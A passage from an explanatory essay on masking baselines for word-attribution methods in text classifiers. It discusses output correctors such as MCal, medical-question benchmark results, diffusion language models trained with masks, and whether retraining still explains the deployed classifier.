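The shift β cancels out of every difference between two outputs, so leave-one-out and Shapley scores are only multiplied by α. If α is positive, their order and signs stay the same. A single corrector can therefore make the baseline neutral without changing the share of the total assigned to "the".

Separate correctors can do more. If every mask contributes −0.05 to the logit and all reviews have 20 words, the 50% corrector can add back 0.5 and the others can make similar corrections, which brings "the" down to 0. But if the collection also includes reviews of 100 words, the 50% corrector receives some inputs with 10 masks and others with 50, which need shifts of 0.5 and 2.5. Grouping the correctors by number of masks would suit this error better.

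Neither version can fix an error that depends on the particular word. In the earlier "surprisingly good" example, "[MASK] good" had a logit of 0.5 when it should have had 2, while "surprisingly [MASK]" correctly had 1. Both inputs have half their words masked, so they go through the same corrector. With a positive α, the corrected logit for "[MASK] good" stays below the one for "surprisingly [MASK]".

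Separate correctors for different masking rates can create new distortions. Suppose a ten-word review has a logit of 3 whether or not "the" is masked. If the corrector for clean inputs doubles the logit and the corrector for inputs with 10% of words masked multiplies it by 1.5, the corrected values are 6 and 4.5. Leave-one-out then gives "the" a score of 1.5, although masking it did not change the original logit. A developer can look for this by checking whether words such as "the" and "of" score near 0 on average after correction.

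### Results on medical questions

Sridhar and colleagues' main language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, on MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The table shows missingness bias averaged over the removal rates:

| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
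| Deleting the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Hiding the words from attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retraining on altered inputs | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal, one corrector per rate | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

MCal removed at least 95% of the measured bias on both datasets, while retraining barely helped. However, the comparison gave MCal an advantage, because it had a corrector for inputs with 90% of the words missing. The retrained model's training inputs rarely had that many missing, since each word was removed with probability one half. In further experiments, mainly on tabular data, a single corrector usually did worse than retraining.

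These results are encouraging for output corrections but don't transfer directly to masked sentiment. The placeholder was an ordinary string, not a token the model had learned to fill in. The classes were answer options, and a bias towards option A isn't comparable to negative sentiment. There is even less evidence that the correction improves explanations for text. The systematic tests of LIME and SHAP used brain scans, and for language the researchers show selected MedQA examples with GPT-4o-mini, another chat model. In one, the correction raised the score of "hematuria", a symptom relevant to the answer, but they say that experts would need to check such changes.

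The experiments also did not include fully masked input, so a tool would apply the 90% corrector to it. A corrector fitted to fully masked sentences of one length would receive the same logits every time, so its best output would be the share of each class among the classifier's clean predictions. If the classifier labels 75% of clean reviews positive, MCal fitted this way would move the baseline to a logit of 1.10. The class-frequency argument therefore applies to this correction as well as to retraining.

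### Models that learn from masks throughout pretraining

Diffusion language models offer the strongest case for [MASK] as a learned baseline, because they are trained on text at every level of masking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that generates text in blocks. For each block of training text, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masks tokens at that rate. The model then predicts the masked tokens.

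Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, argues that removing part of an input is valid if the model saw inputs with similar removals during training. By this definition, replacing a word with [MASK] is valid for Steerling-8B but not for a model trained only to predict the next token. Guide Labs credits Madsen and colleagues with applying the idea in fine-tuning. The company extends it to pretraining, where it expects stronger guarantees because the model's representations are still forming.

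Neither the definition nor the training loss forces the output to be neutral. When every token is masked, the best prediction for a position is the frequency of each token there. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of tokens and "wonderful" 0.01%. The logit for "the" should then be higher by ln 500, or about 6.2. If a developer asks such a model to answer "positive" or "negative", the baseline similarly reflects how often each answer occurs in that setting.

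This training also rarely masks a long text completely, because each block gets an independent masking rate. For a text of two blocks with ten tokens each, the chance that every token is masked is 1 in 121, compared with 1 in 21 if a single rate applied to the whole text. Guide Labs' argument is therefore most convincing for removing a few words or one block, and weaker for a baseline that masks an entire document.

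*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies a version of Integrated Gradients to a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-M. The method masks the whole prompt, keeps the tokens generated so far, and measures how the prompt changes the model's support for its answer. It satisfies completeness, but the masked prompt can still have any score. In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned to classify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it became strongly biased towards "Yes". If that bias is already present when the prompt is masked, it is part of the baseline's score and does not appear in the word scores, whereas if the wording of the question triggers it, it should appear in the prompt's word scores. The paper doesn't report the masked prompt's preference between "Yes" and "No", so its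 results can't separate the two cases.

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of frequent masking in pretraining. If a developer fine-tunes a diffusion model by masking only the answers, the prompts are always intact, so a masked prompt becomes unfamiliar for that task.

### Is it still the same classifier?

The main objection to all these remedies is that they change the model, as Hase and colleagues themselves noted about training on masked inputs. A company that wants to know why its current classifier rejects certain reviews doesn't find out by explaining a replacement.

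Madsen and colleagues reply that the classifier trained with masks should be the one in use. Their procedure trains a single classifier and uses it for the predictions, the explanations and the tests. They contrast this with ROAR, an earlier test by Hooker and colleagues that removes the supposedly important words from the training data and trains new models. Those models are used only for the test, so the results don't directly describe the deployed model. Hase and colleagues object on similar grounds to methods that train a separate model just to evaluate explanations.

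Training on masked sentences is an option for a developer who is still building a classifier and can accept a loss of about half a percentage point. It doesn't help an auditor examining a model already in use. If the auditor retrained the SST-2 model this way, it might no longer score a film made in Afghanistan as negative, and the auditor would then miss the fault the audit was meant to find.

Two models with similar accuracy can still work differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites research in which equally accurate models gave contradictory explanations for the same input. Masked training could plausibly cause such a difference, since a model that often loses its best clue may learn to rely on several weaker ones. An auditor could compare the old and new models' logits on intact sentences, including pairs that differ only in one word, such as "France" versus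 "Afghanistan". This comparison needs no masks, so it can reveal a change in behaviour without relying on either model's baseline.

MCal changes less, but the objection still applies. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend the corrected version for deployment. They found that accuracy stayed comparable or improved at every removal rate, including on clean inputs. A developer could instead keep the original classifier for real reviews and use the corrector only for masked ones. The predictions would then stay the same, but each word score would compare the deployed model's output with a corrected output that model never produces.
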